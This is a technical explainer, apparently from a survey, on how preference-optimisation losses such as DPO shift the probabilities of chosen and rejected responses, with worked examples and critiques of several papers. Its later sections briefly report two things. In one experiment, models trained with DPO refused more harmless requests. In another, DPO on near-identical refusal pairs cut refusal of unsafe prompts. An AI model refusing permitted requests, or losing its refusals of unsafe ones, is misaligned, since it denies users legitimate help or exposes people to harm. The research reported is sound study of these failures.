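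In this example, the squared gradient norms are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. The cosine is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, and the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. The table sets the rejected weight and the learning rate to 1, so only the signs and relative sizes of the changes are meaningful.

| Weight ratio | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Change in the gap between them |
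|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| 5 | +15 | +16 | −1 |

With equal weights $d$, both responses become less likely while the margin grows. The margin changes by $\eta d\,\|v_w-v_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so a pairwise loss improves whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. A weight ratio of 1.5, the ratio of the norms here, makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, but the margin grows slightly more slowly.

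The last row shows a less familiar failure, in which both responses gain probability but the rejected one gains more. At a ratio of 5, the push on the chosen response dominates, and the rejected response gains more because its gradient is longer. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response alone has the same effect on this pair, raising the chosen log-probability by 4 and the rejected one by 5. An added likelihood term can therefore keep the chosen response from losing probability and still slow, or even reverse, the separation of the two.

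The effect of entanglement depends on the norms of the two gradients as well as their similarity, though summaries often mention only similarity. DPO's weight ratio is 1, so its chosen response becomes less likely only when the cosine exceeds $\|v_w\|/\|v_l\|$. If the norms are equal, DPO makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected response less likely, unless the gradients are identical. The more similar the gradients are, the smaller the difference in norms needed to make both responses more likely (if the chosen gradient is longer) or less likely (if the rejected gradient is longer).

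Whether a drop in the chosen response's probability is a problem depends on the data. Yuan and colleagues worry most about safety-critical training and about imitating a stronger model, where the probability of a particular kind of answer matters in itself. Chen and colleagues call raising or preserving the chosen response's probability a natural goal after supervised fine-tuning, but not always the best one. If the chosen response is mediocre, lowering its probability may do no harm, as long as the lost probability goes to something better.

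### Predictions for the losses, and the curves on TL;DR

Yuan and colleagues used these conditions to predict how different losses would behave. They then used nine of these losses to train the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, without any supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Every run used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices, and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

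Suppose the cosine is 0.85, the middle of the range they measured, and the rejected gradient is 20% longer than the chosen one. The band then runs from 1.02 to 1.41. The 20% is an assumption, chosen to test whether one setting can account for all the curves.

DPO has a ratio of 1, just below this band, so the log-probabilities of both responses should fall. R-DPO (Regularised DPO) adds a penalty for differences in length to DPO's margin. This penalty is constant for any given pair, so the two weights stay equal and both log-probabilities should again fall. On Mistral 7B, both tended to fall under both losses, with the rejected one falling further. If the single-pair formula applies here, the rejected gradients were typically at least 11% longer than the chosen ones at a cosine of 0.9, or 25% longer at 0.8, though cosines alone cannot confirm this.

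SPPO's ratio of about 1.25 in the earlier example, with $1/\beta=1000$, falls inside the illustrative band. Yuan and colleagues predict that the chosen response's likelihood should rise more easily than under DPO and that the rejected response's should fall less easily. In the Mistral curves, the chosen likelihood rose and the rejected one fell. The prediction depends on writing SPPO with plain log-probabilities. If the two squares contain log-ratios instead, which are zero at the start, the weights start equal and the first step has the same direction as DPO's.

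An added likelihood term on the chosen response raises the weight ratio of CPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF (Rank Responses to align language models with Human Feedback), which ranks responses by their average log-probability per token. DPOP's penalty also raises the ratio when it is active. The chosen response should therefore become more likely, and the Mistral curves show this for all four methods.

The ratios are far above the band, so this prediction is the easiest to get right. Yuan and colleagues set the strength of the likelihood term to 1. SLiC-HF's weights are then 2 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one while a pair is short of its target margin. CPO's rejected weight can never exceed beta, so its ratio is at least 11 when beta is 0.1. At a cosine of 0.85, the rejected response could then fall only if its gradient were more than nine times as long as the chosen response's. Chen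 and colleagues observe this overshoot in their CPO runs. The cosine was relatively low, which widened the band, but the ratio was often at or above the band's upper edge, and both responses became more likely.

SimPO divides each log-probability by the number of tokens, so its weight ratio is the rejected response's length divided by the chosen one's. IPO has the same ratio in these experiments because the software library that Yuan and colleagues used averages IPO's log-probabilities over tokens. When the two responses are about equally long, the ratio is close to 1 and the conditions are the same as DPO's. When the lengths differ a lot, Yuan and colleagues expect SimPO to separate the responses better than DPO, since the longer response tends to have the larger gradient and length normalisation compensates for this difference.

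How well SimPO compensates depends on how fast gradient norms grow with length. Suppose the rejected response is twice as long and the cosine is 0.8. If norms grow in proportion to length, the band runs from 1.6 to 2.5, and SimPO's ratio of 2 is near the centre. If the gradients of different tokens are mostly unrelated, norms grow only with the square root of length, and the band runs from 1.13 to 1.77. SimPO's ratio is then above the band, so the update raises the likelihood of both responses. DPO's ratio is below the band in both cases.

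The SimPO and IPO curves showed the margin growing without a reliable rise in the chosen response's average log-probability, as the theory allows. However, the curves are weak evidence about SimPO as people normally use it. The Mistral plot's scale extends to about −40 per token, and even an average of −20 means a typical token has a probability of two in a billion. At the shared learning rate, SimPO had evidently severely degraded the model's predictions for at least one of the two responses.

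Yuan and colleagues make no general prediction for KTO, because developers set its two $\lambda$s differently for each task. KTO is not among the nine losses in the curves.

The results on Llama 3 8B were similar. Yuan and colleagues report that the two likelihoods rise and fall together on that model for every loss, which is slightly at odds with their account of SPPO on Mistral, where the two trends move apart. Perhaps the two curves there share short-term fluctuations but have different long-term trends.

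A single assumption about cosines and norms can explain why the DPO curves fall, the SPPO curves diverge and the CPO curves rise. This gives the assumption some support, but it has one free parameter, and the comparison checks only the direction in which the curves move. A sharper test would keep the same loss and change only the weight ratio.

### Giving both gradients the same length

Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy that follows directly from the conditions. Divide each gradient by its own norm before subtracting:

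$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\frac{v_w}{\|v_w\|}-\frac{v_l}{\|v_l\|}$$

This normalised preference optimization weights the chosen gradient by $1/\|v_w\|$ and the rejected gradient by $1/\|v_l\|$, so the weight ratio is $\|v_l\|/\|v_w\|$, the centre of the band. The chosen log-probability changes in proportion to $\|v_w\|(1-\rho)$ and the rejected one in proportion to $-\|v_l\|(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two gradients. To first order, the chosen log-probability therefore rises and the rejected one falls unless the gradients are exactly parallel, but both barely change when the gradients are nearly parallel. In the example, the weights are 1/2 and 1/3, and the changes are +1/3 and −1/2.

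They proposed this update but reported no results for it. Chen and colleagues later tested the same weight ratio in a method they call reward calibration. The method multiplies the chosen weight by $k$ and divides the rejected weight by $k$, where $k$ is the square root of the target ratio over the current ratio. For DPO on the example pair, $k$ is 1.22, so the chosen weight rises from $d$ to $1.22d$ and the rejected weight falls from $d$ to $0.82d$. This changes the gradients but not the value of the loss.

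Computing the exact norms takes a lot of extra compute, because ordinary training computes only the combined gradient, not the two separate ones. Chen and colleagues estimate the norms from the model's output layer, or from the last adapter layers when they train with LoRA, and smooth the ratios over many steps. On Mistral 7B, this added about 24 minutes to an 11-hour run.

They trained models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, mainly on UltraFeedback. On the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO and IPO without calibration often lowered the likelihoods of both responses, and CPO sometimes raised both. With calibration, runs more often reached and stayed in the regime where the likelihood of the rejected response falls and that of the chosen one does not, typically after a short initial phase. This is better evidence for the theory than the TL;DR curves, because calibration changed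 the weight ratio while the loss stayed the same.

It is less clear that the better-behaved likelihoods made better models. The most striking gain was for DPO on Mistral 7B, where calibration raised the average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. But the uncalibrated scores look odd. DPO and DDRO (Direct Density Ratio Optimization, a loss with separate terms for the two responses) had scores identical to two decimals on three of the benchmarks: 11.66 on MMLU-Pro, 29.12 on BBH and 22.70 on ARC. The ARC score is about what guessing would get on its four-choice science questions. Yet the same DPO model solved 37.6% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, about as many as the undamaged models did. A model too damaged to answer multiple-choice questions would probably not do this well at arithmetic, so a fault in the evaluation seems at least as likely as a collapse caused by entangled gradients.

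The other five losses on Mistral changed by at most 0.4 points. On Qwen2.5 7B the changes ranged from −0.05 to +1.33, with DPO gaining 0.48. The comparison of written answers on AlpacaEval 2 is more persuasive. With DeepSeek V3.2 as judge, the calibrated DPO version of the Pythia model had a 70.6% win rate against its baseline. However, Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate for all losses at each model size, so a different learning rate for DPO might have produced some of that gain without calibration.

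### From one pair to a training run

The formulas describe one small step of plain gradient descent on one pair. Chen and colleagues used batches of 32 pairs and AdamW, a common version of Adam, and this setup is much closer to normal practice. Each of these differences affects the argument differently.

The other pairs in a batch also change a pair's log-probabilities. Suppose the example pair has a weight ratio of 1.5, so its own contribution to its chosen log-probability is +1. A second pair has the same weights, and its chosen and rejected gradients have inner products of 2 and 4 with the first pair's chosen gradient. It contributes $1.5\times2-4=-1$, which cancels the first pair's contribution. With 32 pairs, the contributions from the other 31 can easily outweigh a pair's own. A pair's two log-probabilities can then move in any direction, and the chosen one can even fall while the rejected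 one rises.

The original formulas hold for the batch's average log-probabilities if all pairs have the same two weights, as they do in DPO's first step. The average chosen gradient and the average rejected gradient then replace $v_w$ and $v_l$, and the relevant cosine is the one between these two averages. It may well differ from the typical cosine within a pair, because averaging cancels much of what is specific to each text. Once training is under way, DPO's weights vary from pair to pair, so the formulas hold only approximately.

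Yuan and colleagues also tracked DPO on four models using log-probabilities averaged over held-out evaluation pairs. These pairs contribute no gradient to the update, so their likelihoods change only through their similarity to the training pairs. The theory extends to them if their gradients resemble the training gradients on average, which is plausible for data from the same source but is an extra assumption.

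Adam can change the outcome even for a single pair, because it scales each parameter's step separately. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with a chosen gradient of (1.2, 1.6) and a rejected gradient of about (2.83, 1.01), which have the same norms and inner product as in the worked example. With equal weights, plain gradient descent moves the parameters along the difference, (−1.63, 0.59), and lowers the likelihood of both responses. Adam's first step keeps only the signs of this difference, so it moves the parameters along (−1, 1). The chosen log-probability then changes by $1.6-1.2=+0.4$ and the rejected one by $1.01-2.83=-1.82$, so the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls, as desired.

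If Adam's divisors were fixed, the same conditions would hold with each parameter's contribution to the norms and inner products divided by its divisor. The three outcomes would remain, but their thresholds would change. In practice the divisors change, and Adam also carries over part of its direction from earlier batches. Ordinary norms are therefore only a rough guide to the thresholds, though they seem to have been usable for reward calibration.

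The gradients also change over the thousands of steps in a training run, so summing first-order predictions from the starting point would soon give wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues concede that the first-order condition was loose even in a small sentiment experiment with GPT-2. Chen and colleagues intend their equations to show the direction of drift, not to predict exact trajectories. They also found that a run may enter the band only after an early stage outside it, so a chosen response that loses probability in the first few hundred steps may stop losing it later under the same loss.

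## Why rejected responses fall faster, and where the probability goes

Under DPO, the rejected response's log-probability usually falls much further than the chosen one's rises, if it rises at all. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, proposed an explanation that several later papers repeat. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two responses' probabilities and find that it is more sensitive to the rejected response's.

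### The probability-ratio argument

Let $x_w=e^{h_w}$ be the chosen response's relative probability, which is its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference policy. Let $x_l=e^{h_l}$ be the same for the rejected response. The derivatives of the DPO loss are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_w}=-\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}{x_w},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_l}=\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}{x_l}$$

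In absolute value, the derivative with respect to $x_w$ is $x_l/x_w$ times the derivative with respect to $x_l$. Whenever the margin is positive, $x_l$ is smaller than $x_w$, so the rejected response has the larger derivative. Feng and colleagues, who ran no experiments, conclude that DPO lowers the rejected probability faster than it raises the chosen one, and so teaches a model what to avoid while neglecting what to say. They also claim that the ratio is below 1 for any pair, which is slightly overstated because the two derivatives are equal until training produces a margin.

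*InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge et al., 2025) makes the argument with plain probabilities and considers the limit where the rejected response's probability approaches zero and its gradient supposedly becomes extremely large. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan et al., 2025) claims that the ratio between the two gradients becomes infinite.

The derivatives are correct, but gradient descent moves parameters, not probabilities, so the chain rule needs one more factor:

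$$\nabla x_l=x_l\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

This $x_l$ cancels the $1/x_l$ in the derivative, leaving the same weight, $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, on both responses. Likewise, the infinite factor in the SimPER argument multiplies a factor that goes to zero at the same rate.

In the earlier worked example, the relative sizes of the derivatives depend on the choice of variable, even though the update is the same. The log-ratios were +5 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one, so the derivative with respect to relative probability is about 22,000 times larger for the rejected response. The model's own log-probabilities were −115 and −105, so the derivative with respect to plain probability is about 22,000 times larger for the chosen response. With respect to log-probability, both derivatives have a size of 0.027.

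A large derivative doesn't imply fast movement. To first order, a relative probability changes by its current value times the change in its logarithm. If an update moves the two log-probabilities by equal amounts in opposite directions, the smaller relative probability changes less, the reverse of what Feng and colleagues infer.

Rejected responses fall faster partly because of the length of their gradients. The model's final softmax turns a raw score for each token (its logit) into a probability. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has a length near zero when the model is almost certain of that token, and between 1 and $\sqrt2$ when the token is very unlikely. Lowering a rejected token's probability therefore lengthens its gradient, though never beyond $\sqrt2$. If the chosen and rejected gradients have equal weights, the longer rejected gradient can lower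 the chosen response's probability too. *3D-Properties* (2024) makes the probability-ratio argument for whole responses, but its token-level derivation puts the gradients of both responses on the same scale.

A rejected response can also move further than a chosen one, because a log-probability can fall without limit but can't rise above zero. A chosen response that starts at a log-probability of −120 can add at most 120 to the margin. With the best IPO setting that Gorbatovski and colleagues found, the target margin is 500, so at least 380 would have to come from the rejected response. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the related point that the shape of the logarithm amplifies the rejected term even when both responses move as intended.

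### Gradient imbalance as a diagnosis

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, base a remedy on the same derivative. They call a loss balanced if its derivatives with respect to the two plain probabilities cancel on average. They classify DPO as negatively imbalanced, meaning the rejected response has the larger derivative, and blame this imbalance for DPO's sensitivity to noisy data and to mismatches between the dataset and the model's own outputs.

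For a single pair, the classification is right only if the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one. In Meng and colleagues' DPO run, the chosen response had the higher per-token likelihood in only about half the pairs. The comparison with PPO is also uneven. Ma and colleagues call the loss of PPO's reward model balanced because its derivatives with respect to the two rewards are equal in size, but the same is true of DPO's derivatives with respect to its implicit rewards.

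Their first theorem fits badly with the diagnosis. It assumes that each response has a single logit and that the gradients of different logits are equally long and nearly orthogonal. Under these assumptions, DPO raises the chosen logit and lowers the rejected one by the same amount, so an update on one pair cannot lower the chosen response's probability. If that probability falls, the cause must be something the assumptions leave out, such as similarity between the responses.

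Their main method, Balanced-DPO, multiplies the chosen log-ratio by $\lambda_w$ and the rejected one by $1-\lambda_w$, where

$$\lambda_w=\frac{a_l}{a_w+a_l}$$

At the start of training, this gives a weight ratio of $a_l/a_w$. Log-probabilities grow roughly in proportion to length, so the ratio is close to the rejected response's length divided by the chosen one's, as in SimPO. For responses of similar length, $\lambda_w$ is about one half, so the weight ratio hardly changes and the main effect is to halve beta.

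Balanced-DPO nevertheless produced better results than DPO. Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and scored it with separate models of helpfulness and harm. The safety rate rose from 68.2% with DPO to 86.2% with Balanced-DPO, and the helpfulness score rose from −0.69 to 0.78. On Anthropic's HH data, the safety rate rose from 78.3% to 81.9%, with little change in helpfulness. The comparison did not include a DPO run with half the beta, which would have been a useful control.

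A simpler variant is more informative because it changes the gradient without changing the value of the loss. It multiplies the chosen weight by a number between 1 and 1.3 and reached a safety rate of 77.7% on SafeRLHF. Another version, which can also reduce the chosen weight, reached 67.6% and was unstable in training, although it had been the best method on a synthetic task. So a larger chosen weight may well help, whether or not the probability-ratio argument is correct. Ma and colleagues tested this on only one model, which they attribute to their budget.

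### How softmax feeds the likeliest token

When both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must gain probability, because the probabilities sum to one. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked responses resembling the chosen or rejected ones during DPO and found that none of them gained probability. They attribute this to a property of softmax that they call the squeezing effect.

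Suppose a model chooses among a few tokens with probabilities $p_i$, and a training step of size $\eta$ only pushes down the rejected token, whose probability is $p_l$. The logits $z$ change by

$$\Delta z_l=-\eta\,(1-p_l),\qquad \Delta z_i=+\eta\,p_i\ \text{ for every other token}$$

Each of the other tokens gets a boost proportional to its current probability, so the most likely one gets the largest boost. Softmax then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, so tokens with small boosts can end up with less probability than before. The table shows one step with $\eta=1$, a large value chosen for clarity.

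| Token | Unlikely rejected token: before | After | Likely rejected token: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest other token | 70% | 80.3% | 35% | 51.6% |
| Second | 20% | 13.9% | 10% | 11.5% |
| Third | 9% | 5.6% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Rejected token | 1% | 0.2% | 50% | 31.5% |

When the rejected token starts at 1%, it loses less than one percentage point, yet the most likely token gains ten. The other nine or so points come from the remaining two tokens. If one of those two is the kind of token a chosen response would use, training has made it less likely. When the rejected token starts at 50%, it loses enough probability for all the other tokens to gain.

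For this simple kind of model, Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected label always loses probability and the most likely other label always gains some. The effect tends to be stronger when the rejected label is less likely and when the distribution is more peaked. The second tendency fits their observation that the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses fall more during DPO if the model has had more supervised fine-tuning. In a long text, the most likely continuation may be dull, and they suggest that this is why some models repeat phrases after preference training. *SPS* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole sequences, with the most likely sequence absorbing the probability.

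DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which complicates this. When the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the two pushes have equal weights and their effects on all the other logits cancel. In the first example, if the second token were the chosen one, a DPO-style step would raise it from 20% to about 41%. Once the two responses diverge, their tokens follow different texts, so no upward push on a chosen token offsets the downward push on a rejected one in the same context. The squeeze can happen in those rejected contexts, and it affects the chosen response to the extent that the model treats the two responses' contexts as similar. Ren and Sutherland caution that the effect becomes more complicated when both pushes act on sequences.

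DPO's weight should limit the damage because it shrinks as the margin grows, but how quickly it shrinks depends on beta. With beta at 0.1, a margin of 100 reduces the weight to almost nothing. With beta at 0.003, the best value in the tuning by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the same margin leaves the weight at 85% of its value at zero margin. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability, and argues that DPO's weight often fails to suppress them.

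Ren and Sutherland use the effect to explain why DPO tends to work better on-policy, with responses the model itself generated. The model rarely assigns very low probability to its own responses, but it often does to text from people or other models.

### Likelihood displacement and the refusal experiment

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability while the loss improves. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

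The simplest experiment by Razin and colleagues removes most of the factors usually blamed for a drop in the preferred response's probability. The model sees a statement and answers with one token whether it agrees. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, DPO trains it on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens, and the results are averaged over ten such prompts. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes", which is harmless.

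The softmax argument assumes independent logits, so the chosen token must gain probability. In a real model, the logits are linked because they all depend on the same hidden embedding, a vector that summarises the text so far. Each token's logit is the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector, called its unembedding. DPO moves the hidden embedding towards the chosen token's vector and away from the rejected one's, which raises the logit of any token whose vector points in that direction.

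Suppose, as a caricature, that the vectors have a single coordinate for negativity, with "Yes" at −2, "No" at 2 and "Never" at 3. Preferring "No" to "Never" then just means being less negative. If a step lowers the hidden embedding by 0.5, the logit of "No" falls by 1, that of "Never" by 1.5, and that of "Yes" rises by 1. Starting from 85% "No", 10% "Yes" and 5% "Never", the new probabilities are 52%, 46% and 2%. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss demanded, and "Yes" has more than quadrupled. (Training also changes the tokens' vectors, which the caricature ignores.)

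For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen and rejected responses. Then

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\!\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the earlier condition under which equal weights lower the chosen response, but with summed embeddings instead of gradients. Computing it takes only one forward pass per response. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as freely trainable and sets some coefficients to one, so the result needed testing.

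Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback pairs by score, took groups of 512 at five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. Chosen responses gained probability in low-scoring groups, but they consistently fared worse as the score rose, and lost the most probability in the highest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which an earlier paper had proposed as the cause, was not a useful predictor of these changes. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one. For Llama 3 8B, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score.

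They then tried to make two instruction-tuned models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model generated two answers to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, so that refusals could be preferred. The models were already fairly cautious, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of prompts, and a general reward model chose the preferred one.

After DPO, Gemma 2B's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Held-out prompts showed similar drops. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain this. A quirk of the tie-breaking model can't explain it either, because breaking ties at random gave similar results. Training only on pairs of refusals was enough to cause the drop, and so was training only on pairs of compliant answers.

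These answers were on-policy, so Ren and Sutherland's advice has limits. Generating the data with the model itself avoids very unlikely rejected responses, but it also produces pairs of near-identical responses, and these pairs were enough to undo the models' safety training.

### What each remedy does to the weights

Most remedies raise the chosen response's weight or lower the rejected response's. The table shows several of them applied to the pair from the worked example after displacement, with log-ratios of −5 and −15 and log-probabilities of −125 and −115. Both responses have 100 tokens. Beta and $\lambda$ are both 0.1, and Balanced-DPO's $\lambda_w$ is treated as a constant.

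| Method | Chosen weight | Rejected weight | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.027 | 0.027 | 1 |
| Balanced-DPO | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.92 |
| DPOP | 0.076 | 0.038 | 2 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 0.127 | 0.027 | 4.7 |
| InfoPO | 1 | 0.0000003 | about 3 million |
| SimPER | 0.0029 | 0.0032 | 0.90 |
| Suan | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.1 |

DPOP's penalty applies only to pairs whose chosen response is less likely than under the reference model, whereas a likelihood term applies to every pair. In the refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term to DPO prevented the drop.

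InfoPO's loss is $-a_w+x_l$. Its weight on the chosen response is always 1, as in supervised fine-tuning. Its weight on the rejected response is the relative probability $x_l$, which starts at 1 and falls to nearly 0 once that response has lost a few units of log-probability. InfoPO therefore almost stops pushing down unlikely rejected responses, where squeezing is worst, even though the infinite gradient that motivated the method doesn't exist.

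SimPER raises the geometric mean of the chosen response's token probabilities and lowers that of the rejected response. The gradient weight on each response is its geometric mean divided by its length, so each weight shrinks as its response becomes less likely. In this pair, the rejected response is still more likely than the chosen one and gets slightly more weight. If its average log-probability fell to −3 per token while the chosen response's did not change, the chosen weight would be nearly 6 times the rejected weight. In Xiao and colleagues' training curves, the likelihood of chosen responses fell less with SimPER than with SimPO.

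Filtering doesn't change the formula, but it gives both responses in the discarded pairs a weight of zero. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which raised refusal rates more than the likelihood term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset loses a lot of data, though perhaps this matters less here because most pairs contained two answers of the same kind.

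*Suan*, a safety method by Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, starts from the weights and works back to a loss. Their complaint about DPO is nearly the opposite of Feng and colleagues': it gives improbable pairs exactly the same weight as probable ones. With $u$ as the margin between plain log-probabilities, Suan's weights are

$$d_w=\sigma(-u-\tau)-\beta\big(\sigma(h_w)-\tfrac12\big),\qquad d_l=\sigma(-u-\tau)+\beta\big(\sigma(h_l)-\tfrac12\big)$$

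The shared first term is close to 1 while the rejected response is clearly more likely than the chosen one, and close to 0 once the order is right. With whole-response log-probabilities and the selected setting of $\tau=1$, it changes almost abruptly between these values. The second terms pull both responses back towards the reference policy, with a strength of at most $\beta/2$. When a pair is in the right order, only this pull remains, so it moves a displaced chosen response back towards its reference probability and also raises a rejected one that has fallen too far.

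Cherednichenko and Klypa trained base models from eight families, first on instructions and then on safety preferences. DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels, resisted harmful requests best but refused more harmless ones and wrote worse answers. IPO preserved answer quality but gained little safety. Suan came close to DPO's safety without these drawbacks, and on Gemma 2 it avoided the large drop in the likelihood of chosen responses that DPO and SafeDPO showed. However, Suan used settings from its own ablations, while the competing methods used default settings.

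DPO made models refuse too much in these experiments and too little in those by Razin and colleagues, although the likelihood of the chosen responses fell in both. The data probably explain the difference, since a dataset that contrasts safe answers with unsafe ones affects refusals differently from one full of paired refusals.

Another proposal changes the optimiser rather than the loss or the data. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and dampens movement along them.

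### When a falling chosen likelihood is harmless

Any particular long answer has a tiny probability both before and after training, and users will almost never see that exact text, so its decline is harmless as long as the answers that gain probability are at least as good. Razin and colleagues take DPO's success in general instruction-following as a sign that displacement there is often benign. We can distinguish benign displacement from the refusal case by reading what the model now generates, but not from the likelihood curve.

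Displacement is less likely to be harmless in mathematics, because the chosen response is often the correct solution and many similar responses are wrong. The benchmark tables in *SimPER* are consistent with this. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the two losses with a likelihood term, CPO and SLiC, solved about 67% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems, against 50% for DPO and 51% for SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests general answers, DPO and SimPO did better, with length-controlled win rates of 40% and 45%, against 29% for CPO and 27% for SLiC. The SimPER loss scored highest on both benchmarks. The tables may contain a copying error, because the DPO and SimPO rows for the instruction-tuned Mistral agree to two decimals on four benchmarks. But the arithmetic gap also appears for both models trained from base versions.

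## Comparing the two responses or judging each alone

DPO's loss does not change if both responses in a pair lose the same amount of log-probability, but a loss with a separate term for each response generally does. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this difference affects the trained model more than the choice of score, because separate terms train the model partly on something other than ranking. Several developers of such losses see this sensitivity to a shared drop as an advantage, because it can stop the chosen response from losing probability.

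### What a joint shift does to the loss

Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, with beta already included. A pairwise objective is any function of their difference, and a pointwise objective is a sum of two functions of one score each:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=\varphi(s_w-s_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{point}}=\psi_+(s_w)+\psi_-(s_l)$$

Adding the same number $c$ to every score for one prompt leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, because $\varphi\big((s_w+c)-(s_l+c)\big)=\varphi(s_w-s_l)$. If the prompt has several pairs, the sum of their losses is also unchanged. Conversely, if no such shift changes a loss, the loss can depend only on the difference $s_w-s_l$, because choosing $c=-s_l$ turns the two scores into $s_w-s_l$ and 0.

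For a pointwise loss, the rate of change as $c$ moves away from zero is

$$\psi_+'(s_w)+\psi_-'(s_l)$$

With separate logistic terms, $-\log\sigma(s_w)-\log\sigma(-s_l)$, the derivative of the loss with respect to an equal shift in both scores is $\sigma(s_l)-\sigma(-s_w)$. It is zero only when $s_w=-s_l$. Otherwise, shifting both scores by the same small amount in one direction lowers the loss.

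Only losses that are linear in the margin are both pairwise and pointwise. For the rate of change to vanish at all scores, $\psi_+'$ must be a constant and $\psi_-'$ must be minus that constant, so the loss is $-k(s_w-s_l)$ plus a constant. This loss gives every pair the same weight throughout training, which Rafailov and colleagues found can make a language model degenerate.

Gorbatovski and colleagues prove the same result with derivatives. They add up the derivatives of the loss with respect to all the scores for a prompt and call the sum the total score gradient. In a pairwise loss, each pair contributes the same slope twice, with opposite signs, so the sum is zero. When the scores are log-ratios, the sum is the rejected weight minus the chosen weight, so for a pairwise loss the invariance is equivalent to the two weights being equal.

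DPO's derivation relies on this invariance to remove the incomputable term $\beta\log Z(x)$. A model cannot raise or lower the log-ratios of all possible responses to a prompt by the same amount, because their probabilities must sum to one. But it can do so for the two responses in the dataset by taking probability from other responses or moving it to them. Likelihood displacement is a shift of this kind, usually combined with a growing margin.

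### A joint fall under five losses

Lowering both log-ratios of the earlier pair (+5 and −5, with beta at 0.1) by 10 and then by 50 leaves the margin at 10. Each cell gives the chosen weight, then the rejected weight.

| Loss | +5 and −5 | −5 and −15 | −45 and −55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.027, 0.027 | 0.027, 0.027 | 0.027, 0.027 |
| Separate logistic terms | 0.038, 0.038 | 0.062, 0.018 | 0.099, 0.0004 |
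| NCA | 0.007, 0.019 | 0.043, 0.009 | 0.098, 0.0002 |
| APO-Zero | 0.024, 0.024 | 0.024, 0.015 | 0.0011, 0.0004 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.00005, 0.00005 | 20, −20 | 100, −100 |

After the fall of 10, the separate logistic terms have a weight ratio of about 3.4. In the earlier example of entangled gradients, only ratios between 1.25 and 1.8 raised the chosen response and lowered the rejected one. On that pair, a ratio of 3.4 raises both responses, undoing part of the fall, while DPO's ratio of 1 lowers both further. Pointwise losses should therefore resist a joint fall, unlike DPO.

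Pointwise losses differ in how strongly they resist a joint fall in the two responses' rewards. As both rewards fall, separate logistic terms and NCA move the chosen response's gradient weight toward its maximum and the rejected response's toward zero. Cal-DPO adds squared terms to a pairwise term. The squared terms pull each reward toward a target, so the loss changes when both rewards shift by the same amount. When a joint fall leaves both rewards below their targets, Cal-DPO pushes the rejected response up as hard as the chosen one.

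APO-Zero is the weakest of the four. Its weights are largest when a log-ratio is zero and shrink as it moves away from zero in either direction. After a fall of 50, the chosen weight is less than a twentieth of what it was, so APO-Zero does little to raise a chosen response that has fallen far enough. Its weight ratio also can't exceed $e^{\beta m}$ for a positive margin $m$, and that limit is 2.7 here.

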